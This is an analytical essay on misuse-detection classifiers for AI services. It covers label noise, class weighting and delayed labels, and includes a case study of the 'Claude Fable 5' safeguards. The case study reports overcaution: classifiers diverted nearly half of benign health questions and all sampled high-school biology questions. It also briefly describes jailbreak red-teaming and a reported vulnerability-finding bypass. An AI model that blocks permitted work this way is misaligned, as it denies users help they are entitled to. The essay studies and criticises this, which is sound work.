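Parkar and colleagues did not compare the methods at the same false-alarm rate or train the same network without any correction, so their results cannot show whether weighting is better than doing nothing. The macro-F1 scores also depend heavily on a few items, because the rarest attack has only three test examples. Missing one lowers macro-F1 by two points, which is nearly the whole gap between weighting and balanced sampling. The accuracy figures are firmer evidence against balanced sampling, which made about 37 errors on 1,855 test items, compared with 16 for class weights. Balanced sampling also did worst with a second network design.

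Benign traffic made up 74% of that test set, which makes the false alarms look less serious than they would be in deployment. In the best run with class weights, the model had 75% precision on infiltration, an attack from inside the network, and mislabelled 11 of 1,367 benign items as infiltration. At that false-positive rate of 0.8%, a million benign conversations would produce about 8,000 false alarms.

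We have not found a study that compares weighted and plain training at the same false-positive rate on real traffic from a large AI service. Lee's detector of abusive sessions addresses a similar problem, but it was trained on simulated sessions. A provider could run the comparison with data it already has by setting both classifiers to the same false-positive rate on benign traffic and counting the misuse each one finds. It would need many test cases to detect a small gain. For example, if the weighted classifier caught five cases that the plain one missed, and missed one that the plain one caught, a split at least that uneven would still occur by chance about 22% of the time.

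## What noisy and late labels do to a reweighted misuse detector

The comparisons so far rely on the labels being correct. Label errors matter more with class weights than in ordinary training, because the weights emphasize the rare class, where wrong labels are most concentrated.

### How a few wrong labels swamp a rare class

Suppose a million sessions contain 100 cases of misuse. Labellers find all 100, but they also wrongly mark 0.1% of the benign sessions as misuse. That error rate would be excellent for almost any labelling process, but it produces about 1,000 false misuse labels, so roughly nine in ten misuse labels are wrong. If the labellers instead missed half of the misuse, only 50 of about 999,000 benign labels would be wrong, but the detector would lose half of its real examples of misuse.

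A class weight multiplies the influence of wrong misuse labels on training without changing their proportion. Without class weights, benign sessions mislabelled as misuse hold 0.1% of the total weight. With a weight of 1,000 on misuse, they hold 48%, about as much as all the correctly labelled benign sessions, while real misuse holds 5%.

Let α be the share of benign sessions that labellers wrongly mark as misuse, and β the share of misuse that they miss. If the errors are random, a session with a true probability p of being misuse has a misuse label with probability

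p̃ = α + (1 − α − β)p.

The probability that a session is labeled misuse rises with p, its true probability of misuse, so a perfect learner would still rank the sessions correctly, but its threshold would be wrong. With α at 0.1%, even a session that cannot be misuse has a 0.1% chance of a misuse label. At a cost ratio of 1,000, the expected-cost threshold is 1/1,001, just below that, so the operator would flag all million sessions. Calibration doesn't help if the calibration labels contain the same errors. An operator who knew α and β could solve the formula for p, but a small error in α would be larger than the true prevalence.

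Real labelling errors are rarely random. Labellers are more likely to mark a security professional's question as misuse than a request for a recipe. In the earlier example, 1,000 of the benign conversations came from security professionals asking about malware. If labellers mark 500 of them as misuse, a learner will give such conversations at least a 50% probability of misuse and rank them alongside real attacks. Changing the threshold cannot correct this, and adding a class weight makes it worse.

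Misuse is rare enough that a reviewer could check all 1,100 misuse labels for errors in about 37 hours, at two minutes each. Doing so would improve the training data more than any choice of weight.

### Why boosting chases wrong labels

AdaBoost raises the weight of every item that the ensemble gets wrong according to its label. If a benign session is labelled as misuse, the ensemble's correct answer counts as a mistake, and the session's weight grows as the ensemble becomes more confident in that answer. At a score of −3, the session has e³ (about 20) times the weight of a session on the decision boundary. The logistic loss in gradient-boosted trees limits this factor to two, so label errors affect those trees less. A class weight multiplies the mislabelled session's influence in both methods.

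Dietterich (1999) measured how wrong labels affect AdaBoost in *An Experimental Comparison of Three Methods for Constructing Ensembles of Decision Trees*. On 33 tasks with their original labels, AdaBoost was usually the most accurate method. Dietterich then gave random wrong labels to 5%, 10% or 20% of the items in nine of the tasks. The table shows the number of tasks on which AdaBoost was significantly better or worse than a single C4.5 tree, and the same comparison with bagging. Bagging trains each tree on a random resample of the data and combines their predictions by vote.

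| Wrong labels | AdaBoost against a single tree | AdaBoost against bagging |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 6 better, 0 worse | 5 better, 0 worse |
| 5% | 3 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 5 worse |
| 10% | 2 better, 3 worse | 1 better, 6 worse |
| 20% | 3 better, 6 worse | 0 better, 6 worse |

Dietterich warns that the significance test is somewhat too likely to detect differences, but the reversal is large and appears at only 5% noise. Dietterich also tracked the weights on one medical data set with 20% wrong labels. The mislabelled items soon held half of the total weight, so on average each weighed four times as much as a correctly labelled one.

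The error rate in the misuse example is 0.1%, but a class weight of only 53 gives the mislabelled sessions 5% of the total weight, which is comparable to Dietterich's 5% error rate. The comparison is rough, because Dietterich's errors affected every class and the errors in the misuse example affect only one.

Long and Servedio (2009) proved in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters* that a gentler loss does not remove the problem. Their theorem covers algorithms that add up weak learners to minimise a convex loss, such as the exponential or logistic loss. For any such loss and any rate of random label errors, however low, they construct a data set that the algorithm can learn perfectly from clean labels, but on which it gets half of the items wrong when trained with the noisy labels.

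Their data set has four items, all positive, and two features that also serve as the weak learners. With AdaBoost's loss and 10% wrong labels, one version of it leads to the score 1.27x₁ + 2.01x₂:

| Item | x₁ | x₂ | Score | Decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1.27 | right |
| B and C (identical) | 0.05 | −0.05 | −0.04 | wrong |
| D | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.57 | right |

The first feature alone would classify all four items correctly. But a tenth of the copies of item A have a negative label, and a large vote for the first feature produces a very large loss on those copies. The algorithm can reach a lower total loss by voting for the second feature, which helps item D more than it hurts B and C. Long and Servedio show that neither stopping early nor limiting the size of the votes prevents this kind of failure.

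This is a worst case, built for a particular loss and noise rate. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2022), in *What killed the Convex Booster?*, also argue that the linear score causes the failure, rather than boosting or convex losses. They designed a boosting algorithm that can build several kinds of model and ran it on the same data. Linear scores failed, but decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers made the best possible predictions. A tree can give each group of items its own score, so it can limit the loss on A without misclassifying B and C.

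Mansour and colleagues' guarantee for trees is weaker when the two classes have unequal costs. With equal costs, the tree makes the same decisions as it would with clean labels as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. With a threshold below 50%, the share of wrong labels must be lower than the threshold. At a cost ratio of 1,000, that limit is about 0.1%, the same as in the arithmetic above. They also assume that the training data cover every possible item, so the guarantee doesn't account for the risk that a tree memorises individual wrong labels, which is serious when there are only 100 real examples.

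Another remedy is to stop giving ever more weight to items the model gets very wrong. BrownBoost, an algorithm by AdaBoost's co-inventor Yoav Freund, does this with a non-convex loss, and *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experimental support for it. Like Borderline-SMOTE, though, BrownBoost could ignore the first example of a new attack.

### A simulated service with three sets of labels

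Operators rarely know which of their labels are wrong. Lee avoids this problem by simulating an AI service, where the true label of every session is known. The detector is a gradient-boosted model that sorts sessions into benign and eight kinds of misuse. One kind is distillation, in which a competitor copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers in bulk.

The simulator draws a type of campaign, a type of actor and the actor's skill level. It then creates the accounts and generates their sessions day by day. The service responds with rate limits and suspensions, and skilled campaigns adapt. A distillation campaign has about 12 accounts on average and begins with harmless cover traffic. It ends once it has covered 80% of its target topics or lost 70% of its accounts. While active, its accounts resemble heavy benign users in session and request counts, but they send requests at more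 regular intervals.

Lee records three versions of each label:

| Labels | Source | Misuse among test sessions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | The simulator | 3.22% |
| Investigated | Analysts' confirmed verdicts, typically 14 to 90 days late | 0.70% |
| Operational | The service's own enforcement decisions, with delays and errors | 1.47% |

The detector trains on the operational labels because they are mostly what a real safety team has. A labelling error applies to a whole account, as it would if an analyst misjudged its owner. Lee puts each account in only one of the training, validation and test sets, and trains only on sessions from before the test period. The detector uses measurements that a real service could make, such as request timing and the number of accounts that share a device. Lee adds noise to many of these measurements and excludes signals that would nearly reveal the correct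 label.

### Class weights with a floor for benign sessions

XGBoost's scale_pos_weight handles only two classes, so Lee gives each of the nine classes its own weight. The starting point is inverse frequency. With N sessions in total and nₖ in class k, the weight is

wₖ = N / (9nₖ).

This gives all nine classes the same total weight, so the eight kinds of misuse together hold 89% of it. A session from the rarest class weighs 1,407 times as much as a benign one. Lee expected such weights to make the model memorise wrong labels and raise false alarms on any unusual behaviour, so he or she made two changes. The first takes the square root of every weight, which reduces that ratio to about 38. The second sets a minimum for the benign weight, which raises it to match the heaviest misuse class.

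Lee illustrates the result with a hypothetical million sessions:

| Class | Sessions | Inverse frequency | Final weight | Final weight relative to benign |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Benign | 985,000 | 0.11 | 12.6 | 1.00 |
| Bot farm | 4,100 | 27.1 | 5.2 | 0.41 |
| Distillation | 3,200 | 34.7 | 5.9 | 0.47 |
| Jailbreak | 2,600 | 42.7 | 6.5 | 0.52 |
| Harmful use | 1,400 | 79.4 | 8.9 | 0.71 |
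| Denial of service | 1,100 | 101.0 | 10.1 | 0.80 |
| Agentic misuse | 1,000 | 111.1 | 10.5 | 0.83 |
| Credential abuse | 900 | 123.5 | 11.1 | 0.88 |
| Data extraction | 700 | 158.7 | 12.6 | 1.00 |

With the floor, a benign example weighs as much as one from the heaviest misuse class and more than one from any of the other seven. Misuse holds 1.5% of the total weight without any weighting, and would hold about 25% with the square root alone, but the floor reduces it to 0.9%. The scheme still favours rare kinds of misuse over common ones, but it also favours benign traffic over misuse, which is the opposite of what class weights are for. This is true whatever the class sizes, because the floor always matches the weight of the heaviest misuse class.

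The class weights have a large effect on decisions. If jailbreak and benign are the only plausible classes for a session, an ideal model trained without class weights picks jailbreak when its probability is above 50%. Inverse-frequency weights lower that threshold to 0.3%, and Lee's final weights raise it to 66%.

Lee describes the floor as a heuristic that works well in practice, but does not report results for a detector without the weights or without the floor. The detector's performance is therefore not evidence for or against reweighting. Low weights on misuse may even be sensible when so many misuse labels are wrong, but showing this would also require a comparison.

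### Better than its own labels

Lee graded the same detector against each set of labels:

| Labels used for grading | AUPRC | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | Precision at that threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True | 0.993 | 99.3% | 76.7% |
| Investigated | 0.609 | 80.1% | 36.0% |
| Operational | 0.313 | 37.9% | 36.0% |

The detector separates misuse from benign sessions almost perfectly, but it looks mediocre when measured against the operational labels. Lee concludes that teams who grade detectors against such labels may badly underestimate how well the detectors work.

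The labels can also lead an operator to choose the wrong threshold. At a measured false-positive rate of 1%, the operational figures imply about 15,400 flags per million sessions. Because the true ranking is nearly perfect, almost all of the flagged sessions are real misuse, but they make up only about 48% of the 32,200 real cases. The operator would see a precision of 36% and might raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, even though most of the apparent false alarms are real misuse. Lowering the threshold would catch nearly all the remaining misuse at a true false-positive rate of 1%.

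The detector learned so well from poor labels partly because of how Lee simulated the errors. An account's chance of getting a wrong label depends on its type, not on how suspicious it looks. Such errors distort the probabilities but largely preserve the ranking, as the formula for p̃ implies. If the simulator had concentrated the false labels on benign researchers who resemble attackers, the detector would probably have learned to flag researchers.

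The simulated misuse is also much more common than the 0.01% in the running example, where a 1% false-positive rate limits precision to about 1%. The labels would be much less accurate at that prevalence. The operational ROC AUC of 0.842 suggests that roughly 30% of the operational misuse labels belong to benign sessions, because a real case outranks a benign session nearly every time, but a mislabelled benign session outranks another benign session only about half the time. That would mean the service mislabels about 0.5% of benign sessions. With the same error rate and only 100 real cases in a million sessions, about 98% of the misuse labels would be wrong.

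Lee acknowledges that real traffic is likely harder. Simulated accounts never switch between kinds of misuse. The simulator also builds in assumptions about how attackers behave, such as the steady topic coverage of a distillation campaign, and the detector relies heavily on those patterns. Lee leaves open how circular the good results are.

### Thresholds for each kind of misuse

Identifying the kind of misuse is harder than detecting misuse. Lee first assigned each session the class that the detector rated most probable. That class was almost never distillation or jailbreak, even though the detector ranked sessions of both kinds well.

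Lee attributes this to the large majority of benign sessions, but missing labels are probably part of the cause. Only 10% of distillation sessions in the simulation ever receive a label. If that share holds for the operational labels, a session that is certainly distillation has a 10% chance of a distillation label and a 90% chance of a benign one. The final class weights then reduce the 10% to about 5%. The detector predicts benign because it is the most probable label.

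Lee then tried several other decision rules. The most successful labels a session benign if its benign probability is at least 95%. Otherwise, it divides the probability of each kind of misuse by that kind's own threshold and picks the kind with the highest ratio, or benign if no ratio is above 1. For example, suppose a session has probabilities of 90% for benign, 6% for jailbreak and 4% for denial of service, and the thresholds for the last two are 2% and 3%. The rule picks jailbreak, because its probability is three times its threshold, while the probability of denial of service is only about 1.3 times its threshold.

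This rule raised macro-F1 from 0.295 to 0.489 with the same trained model. The results for each kind of misuse, graded on the true labels, were:

| Class | AUPRC | F1, most probable class | F1, separate thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak | 0.883 | 0.006 | 0.830 |
| Bot farm | 0.801 | 0.475 | 0.379 |
| Distillation | 0.794 | 0.000 | 0.653 |
| Denial of service | 0.661 | 0.616 | 0.513 |
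| Credential abuse | 0.615 | 0.451 | 0.337 |
| Harmful use | 0.249 | 0.040 | 0.466 |
| Data extraction | 0.135 | 0.073 | 0.184 |
| Agentic misuse | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.042 |

Results for jailbreak and distillation improved greatly without any retraining. Lee tuned the thresholds on the flawed operational labels, so even poor labels can be good enough for tuning thresholds, at least when the errors are random. The rule made three other classes worse. A simpler rule, which also labels an example benign only when the benign probability is high but otherwise picks the most probable kind of misuse, raised the F1 score for bot farms to 0.695 but left distillation at 0.022.

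Agentic misuse, in which someone uses the model's tools to mount attacks, stayed at 0.042 or below under every rule. Its AUPRC of 0.006 means the detector barely ranks these sessions above others, so no threshold can separate them. Lee suggests that there may be too few examples or that the features don't capture the signal.

### Late labels in payment fraud

Payment companies have studied late labels on real traffic for years. *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, by Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, describes the labelling process behind a data set of more than 75 million card payments. Investigators phone the cardholders behind a small number of alerts each day, which gives prompt and fairly reliable labels. The company learns of other frauds only when customers dispute a payment. If nobody disputes a payment within a set period, such as a month, the company treats it as genuine and adds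 it to the training data.

An AI service would have to rely on such default labels even more. A cardholder has a reason to check the bill, but the victim of a phishing email usually doesn't know which chatbot wrote it, so misuse that the service overlooks tends to stay labeled benign in the training data. The labels that investigators supply promptly have a different bias, because investigators see only what the current detector has flagged.

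In *TRIDENT-Seq*, Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how long fraud labels took to arrive at Ant International, a large payment company. For payments made in April and May 2026, the table shows the share of fraud labels known by late October that had arrived after a given time. The last column gives the equivalent share for distillation in Lee's simulation, calculated from the simulation's assumed delays and counting only sessions that ever get a label.

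| Days after the event | Payment fraud | Simulated distillation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 66% | 1% |
| 60 | 86% | 21% |
| 90 | 94% | 50% |
| 120 | 98% | 72% |

An operator who trains on month-old payments treats a third of the known fraud as genuine. Waiting three months corrects most of those labels, but then the newest training data are three months old.

Delay can also distort class weights. In Lee's simulation, labels for denial-of-service attacks arrive within a day, while those for distillation take a median of 90 days. After 60 days, an inverse-frequency weight for distillation would be nearly five times too large, because slow labeling makes distillation look rarer than it is. Some operators estimate the final number of cases from the early ones and the usual pattern of delays. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that this fails if the speed of reporting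 changes, and that early labels may not represent all fraud.

Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) trained one classifier on the investigators' prompt labels and another on the delayed ones, then combined their outputs. On two real card data sets, this could substantially improve the precision of alerts compared with pooling all the labels. They attribute the gain to adapting faster to changes in fraud, since the few recent labels have little influence among the many old ones in a pooled training set.

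### When misuse changes

Fraudsters change their methods to avoid detection, and so do people who misuse AI services. *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026) tested fraud detectors on four successive periods, and AUPRC fell by 45–49% between the first and the last. Fraud became about a tenth less common partway through, which lowers AUPRC by itself, but not enough to explain most of the fall. Retraining kept F1 6.4–9.5% higher than never updating the detector, though performance still declined.

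Late labels make such changes hard to notice. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) points out that, before the labels arrive, an operator can detect a change in fraud only if the inputs change too. A surge of requests in an unusual format would be visible at once. If attackers instead learn to write like ordinary programmers, the traffic looks the same as before, and the detector's flag rate may even fall.

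Unlabelled data can reduce the dependence on labels. Han and colleagues first trained a neural network on 24.5 million payment histories without any fraud labels. It learned to match the earlier part of a customer's history to a summary of what the customer did next. They then fine-tuned it on labelled payments, with class weights that gave fraud and genuine payments equal total weight. On a digital-wallet business, they compared it with the same network trained from scratch, letting each flag 0.5% of payments:

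| Training | Labelled frauds | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From scratch | 76 | 3.3% |
| From scratch | 732 | 10.4% |
| Pretrained on unlabelled histories | 76 | 27.8% |
| Pretrained on unlabelled histories | 732 | 28.3% |

Both networks used the same weighting rule and flagged the same share of payments, so neither the weights nor the threshold can explain the difference. Pretraining helped far more than a nearly tenfold increase in labelled frauds. The gains were smaller on two other businesses, where many customers had no payment history. Han and colleagues did not test the network without class weights.

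They also compared the system with the company's existing XGBoost model on live payments from small merchants. Once a payment is blocked, nobody can confirm whether it was fraudulent, which makes recall hard to measure, so for the first eight weeks the models only scored payments. The 0.5% of payments that the new system scored highest contained 29.8% of the fraud, compared with 7.4% for XGBoost. An AI provider could also test a new misuse detector without letting it block anything, while keeping its existing safeguards on. But people would need to review a random sample of sessions, because few victims would report the misuse that the detector missed.

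## How many false alarms benign users bear: Claude Fable 5

Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a provider deliberately blocking many harmless requests in order to miss less misuse. Anthropic has not said that it used class weights. The closest it comes is in its *System Card* (2026) for a later version, Fable 5.1, where it mentions weighting the training data for its cybersecurity classifiers towards long tasks that the model carries out by itself. That changes which tasks the examples cover, and Anthropic does not say that harmful examples counted for more than benign ones. But giving harmful examples a higher class weight also moves the boundary towards caution if the threshold stays the same, so the case still shows how such a move can affect benign users.

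### The safety margin and the fallback

Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a small number of vetted partners, but it has stronger safeguards. These are chiefly classifiers that look for requests involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation. When a classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

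Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company tuned its blocking of cybersecurity requests, which range from clearly benign through ambiguous to clearly harmful. Anthropic wants to block the ambiguous requests as well as the harmful ones. As a safety margin, it also blocks some requests that it knows are probably benign, and it made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

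The margin catches harmful requests that the classifier scores too low, and gives some protection against disguised requests. Suppose a plain request for attack code scores 40%, and an attacker finds a wording that cuts the score to 4%. The disguise works if the threshold is 10% but fails if it is 1%. However, the lower threshold also flags every benign request that scores between 1% and 10%.

Anthropic's count of false positives leaves out some benign users whose requests are blocked. Anthropic treats a vaccine researcher's question about growing a virus as dual-use, meaning the answer could be used for good or harm, so it considers blocking the question correct. If the misuse class contains only requests from people who intend harm, blocking the researcher's question is also a false alarm.

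### Five months of revisions

Anthropic changed the safeguards several times in 2026:

| Date | Change | Reported effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 June | Fable 5 launches with almost all biology blocked | Fallback in under 5% of sessions on average |
| 30 June | Retrained cybersecurity classifier | More flags on benign coding and debugging |
| 7 August | New biology rules, training data and classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
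| 1 September | Fable 5.1, which may look for flaws in source code | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session |
| 9 November | Fable 5.2 | 55% fewer blocked requests in early tests |

The June retraining followed a report by researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable 5 to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone because it could not check users' nationality. Anthropic's own tests then showed that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, so by its account the bypass gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. It classed the bypass as a borderline case for the safeguards but still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags routine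 programming more often.

In August, Anthropic revised the biology classifier's written rules to exempt benign uses in more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier, much as it had trained its earlier Constitutional Classifiers. In Anthropic's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork should now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fall back, but to the newer Opus 5.

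The 85% drop in fallbacks does not by itself show that the classifier got better at telling requests apart, because raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks. Anthropic says that the boundary moved towards the harmful end and that the classifier became better at discerning subtle differences. Separating the effects of these two changes would require the miss rate before and after the update, but Anthropic says only that the new classifier "would still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

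The September figure reflects both a change in accuracy and a change in policy. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* first describes the improvement as 60% fewer false positives, then as about 60% fewer interventions per session for users of Claude Code, its programming tool. Part of the drop came from letting the model search source code for vulnerabilities. Allowing a type of request that used to be blocked reduces interventions even if the classifier is no more accurate.

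The system card has better evidence of a real improvement. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and had a language model pick out the purely defensive sessions. Fable 5.1's safeguards blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's did, but more than Opus 5's did. Anthropic says it chose a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is better at cyberattacks. False positives can decrease despite the wider margin if the new classifier gives ordinary programming lower scores, because fewer benign requests then fall inside the margin.

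Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) confirms that the November version keeps strong safeguards in both fields. Pogorelec's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports the 55% figure and adds that Anthropic considers the safeguards as strong as the previous model's. The percentages in the table have different bases, so multiplying them would not give the total reduction since June.

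### Five hundred health questions

An average over all sessions does not show which users are affected. Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, examined one large group in the four days before the suspension. They took the first 500 questions, in alphabetical order, from a public collection of 3,173 health questions that people had typed into search engines. They entered each question once into Fable 5, in a new session with default settings.

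The safeguards sent 243 of the 500 questions (48.6%) to Opus 4.8. Fable 5 answered another 236 in full. It started to answer the remaining 21, but a safety notice cut the answer off partway through. The fallback rate varied greatly by subject:

| Subject | Questions | Sent to fallback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oncology | 36 | 88.9% |
| Reproduction and obstetrics | 29 | 79.3% |
| Infectious disease | 50 | 68.0% |
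| Other or general | 223 | 42.6% |
| Musculoskeletal | 19 | 31.6% |
| Ear, nose, throat and eyes | 33 | 27.3% |
| Mental and behavioural health | 19 | 26.3% |

Several of these groups are small, so the order of neighbouring rows means little, but chance cannot explain the overall spread.

The words in a question predicted well whether the safeguards would divert it. They diverted 27 of the 30 questions that contained "cancer", 21 of the 22 with "survive", 47 of the 54 with "cured" and all ten with "spread", but none of the 21 questions about treatment. They sent "Can a heart failure be cured?" to Opus 4.8, while Fable 5 answered "How can I stop heart palpitations?" Fable 5 also answered a question about whether high blood pressure can cause blue lips, but not the same question about low blood pressure.

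Adiniaev and colleagues caution that wording is correlated with subject matter, since questions about survival are often about cancer. They did not reword any question to see whether the result changed. Still, asking whether a cancer is survivable is no more help in making a weapon than asking how to stop palpitations. The pattern resembles that of OpenAI's early hate classifier, which reacted to the names of groups.

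The alphabetical sample contained too many questions about prognosis, because such questions often begin with the same words. Adjusting for this hardly changed the result, giving estimates of 47.5% and 48.8% for the full collection. Two other limits matter more. Nobody independently checked that every question was benign, although the examples look harmless. The researchers also did not record whether Opus 4.8 then answered, so the 48.6% measures how often people lost access to Fable 5, which is a smaller harm than going without an answer.

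The figure also dates from June. If the 85% reduction applied evenly to these questions, the rate would now be about 7%, or 36 of the 500. Adiniaev and colleagues suggest repeating the test on the later safeguards, which would show whether the reduction was even.

### How a low average hides a high rate

The overall fallback rate is the sum, over all groups of users, of each group's share of traffic multiplied by its own rate. Suppose health questions make up 5% of sessions and fall back 48.6% of the time, while everything else falls back 2% of the time. The overall rate is

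0.05 × 48.6% + 0.95 × 2% = 4.3%,

which is under 5%. Anthropic's average and the health study are therefore compatible as long as health questions are a small part of traffic. They could make up at most about a tenth of it, even if nothing else ever triggered the classifiers.

The comparison is not exact, because Anthropic counts sessions and the study counts single questions, and a session with several questions has more chances of a fallback. If each health question had a 48.6% chance of a fallback and the outcomes were independent, 86% of sessions with three such questions would include at least one.

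Other testers found rates across almost the whole possible range. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collects results from companies that test AI models. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small test by an unnamed author, used 120 multiple-choice exam questions. The table sets these results beside the two figures above:

| Requests | Share flagged |
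| --- | --- |
| Exam questions on mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |
| Exam questions on computer security | 0 of 15 |
| All sessions, according to Anthropic | under 5% |
| Ten tests of economically useful tasks, run by Artificial Analysis | about 8% |
| Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks | about 35% |
| Consumer health questions | 48.6% |
| Exam questions on virology | 11 of 15 |
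| Exam questions on high-school biology | 15 of 15 |

The safeguards blocked more of the high-school biology questions than of the virology questions. With only 15 of each, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in ten. But one of the blocked questions was about natural selection in giraffes, so the classifier was reacting to biology as a subject. Since Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology at launch, much of this blocking was intended.

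Moving the boundary towards caution usually concentrates false alarms in this way. Suppose benign questions about cancer score 0.05% and benign questions about cooking score 0.00001%. Lowering the threshold from 1% to 0.01% flags all the cancer questions and none of the cooking ones. Keeping the old threshold and using a class weight of 100 would have almost exactly the same effect. The people who ask about cancer then get all the extra false alarms, while the average false-alarm rate barely changes.

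### Evening out the burden with group weights

A provider might hope to correct this unevenness with more weights, this time chosen by group as well as by class. A method of this kind is common in work on fairness, and a November 2026 simulation by Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, shows how it can go wrong. It gives an item from group s and class c the weight

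w = P(s) × P(c) / P(s and c).

The weight is below 1 for any combination that is more common than it would be if group and class were unrelated.

In one of their set-ups, a group with 20% of the records had a prevalence of 13.5% and the other group had a prevalence of 10%, so the overall prevalence was 10.7%. A positive item in the small group gets a weight of 0.107/0.135, or 0.79, while one in the large group gets 1.07. Positives therefore count less in training if they come from the group with the higher prevalence.

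The weights brought the two groups' miss rates closer together, but about three-quarters of that narrowing came from making the small group worse off. Its miss rate rose by 6 percentage points, or about 82 more missed cases for every 10,000 members. The pattern held for six kinds of classifier, from logistic regression to neural networks. Overall accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who tracked only that figure would not have noticed the harm to the small group.

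This technique differs from class reweighting, and it shifted misses rather than false alarms. The simulated events were also about a thousand times as common as misuse in the running example. The mechanism could still matter for a provider. If biology questions are a small share of traffic but contain more misuse than average, group weights would reduce false alarms among them partly by letting through more biological misuse, where a miss may do the most harm.

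### What Anthropic has published about misses

Several of Anthropic's four announcements from June to September give test results, but none gives the share of real misuse that gets past Fable's safeguards. At launch, Anthropic reported that an outside partner had sent Fable 5 harmful single requests about planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defences. Fable 5 complied with none of them, even when the partner added any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques (ways of wording a request to get around safeguards). Outsiders paid to attack it spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a whole class of harmful behaviour, but the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

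The system card for Fable 5.1 comes closest to a recall figure. Anthropic measured the share of a set of harmful cybersecurity examples that the safeguards flagged, and reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" the test. Such a result can hide a small miss rate, because a classifier that misses 1% of harmful requests would still get a perfect score on 100 examples about 37% of the time. The set also contains only examples that Anthropic recognised as harmful, so it cannot measure recall on misuse that nobody has recognised yet.

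The August announcement gives no recall figure for biology, where Anthropic accepted the most false alarms. Anthropic could publish one without revealing the rules, for example by reporting recall on a fixed set of harmful requests before and after the update. Outsiders could then judge how much of the 85% came from a better classifier and how much from a more permissive boundary.

### The defence and the criticism

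Anthropic defends the broad biology block by citing the size of the possible harm. Its tests showed that Fable 5 could significantly help someone developing a biological weapon. Anthropic also argues that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the model by weeks or months for all users, including those with no interest in biology.

In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that users who dislike falling back to Opus 5% of the time should compare that with using Opus all the time, because Anthropic was never going to release Fable 5 without safeguards. Mowshowitz still wants Anthropic to reduce the fallback rate to 1% and then to 0.1%, since the vast majority of requests are not malicious.

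The running example helps to test this defence. At a fallback rate of 5%, a million conversations produce 50,000 fallbacks, and at most 100 of them can be misuse. That is about 500 false alarms for each case caught, so by the expected-cost rule the safeguards are worth having if a miss is more than 500 times as bad as a fallback. That is easy to accept for a request that could help someone make a weapon, but harder for routine debugging, where the worst outcome may be help with a flaw that many weaker models could also find. Even at Mowshowitz's target of 0.1%, at least nine in ten fallbacks would be false alarms.

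The ratio also treats all fallbacks as equally minor. Adiniaev and colleagues worry most about the answers that broke off partway, because the reader gets part of a medical answer without the qualifications that usually follow. They also object that audits of medical AI count unsafe answers but rarely count safe questions that a model declines. Audits could therefore miss an update that doubled the fallback rate on health questions, though they would catch a similar rise in invented facts.

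The Batch also objects that the safeguards make it hard for customers to know what they are buying. A benchmark score may describe Fable 5, Opus 4.8 or a mixture of the two, and Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. Anthropic concedes much of the practical criticism, and said in August that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

The argument from delay justifies the false alarms only until a better classifier can be built. In biology that took about two months, and Fable 5 was unavailable to everyone for almost three weeks of that time. If the revised classifier still flags harmful requests as reliably as Anthropic suggests, the earlier false alarms resulted from releasing the model early, and safety did not permanently require them.

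### Making each false alarm cheaper

A provider can also reduce the effect of a false alarm on the user, and the fallback to Opus 4.8 is the main example. With fallback switched on, the testing company Vals AI measured 93% accuracy for Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Accuracy fell to 56% when Vals AI counted every flagged question as a failure, so Opus 4.8 had correctly answered more than a third of the questions.

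Opus 4.8 is a less adequate substitute for work that needs the stronger model. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed itself, while the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The tasks in the two groups differ, so this is only a rough measure of the loss. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.1's performance on cybersecurity tasks is nearly identical to that of Opus 4.8 because the classifiers fire so consistently. A security researcher whose work they block therefore gains almost nothing from the newer model.

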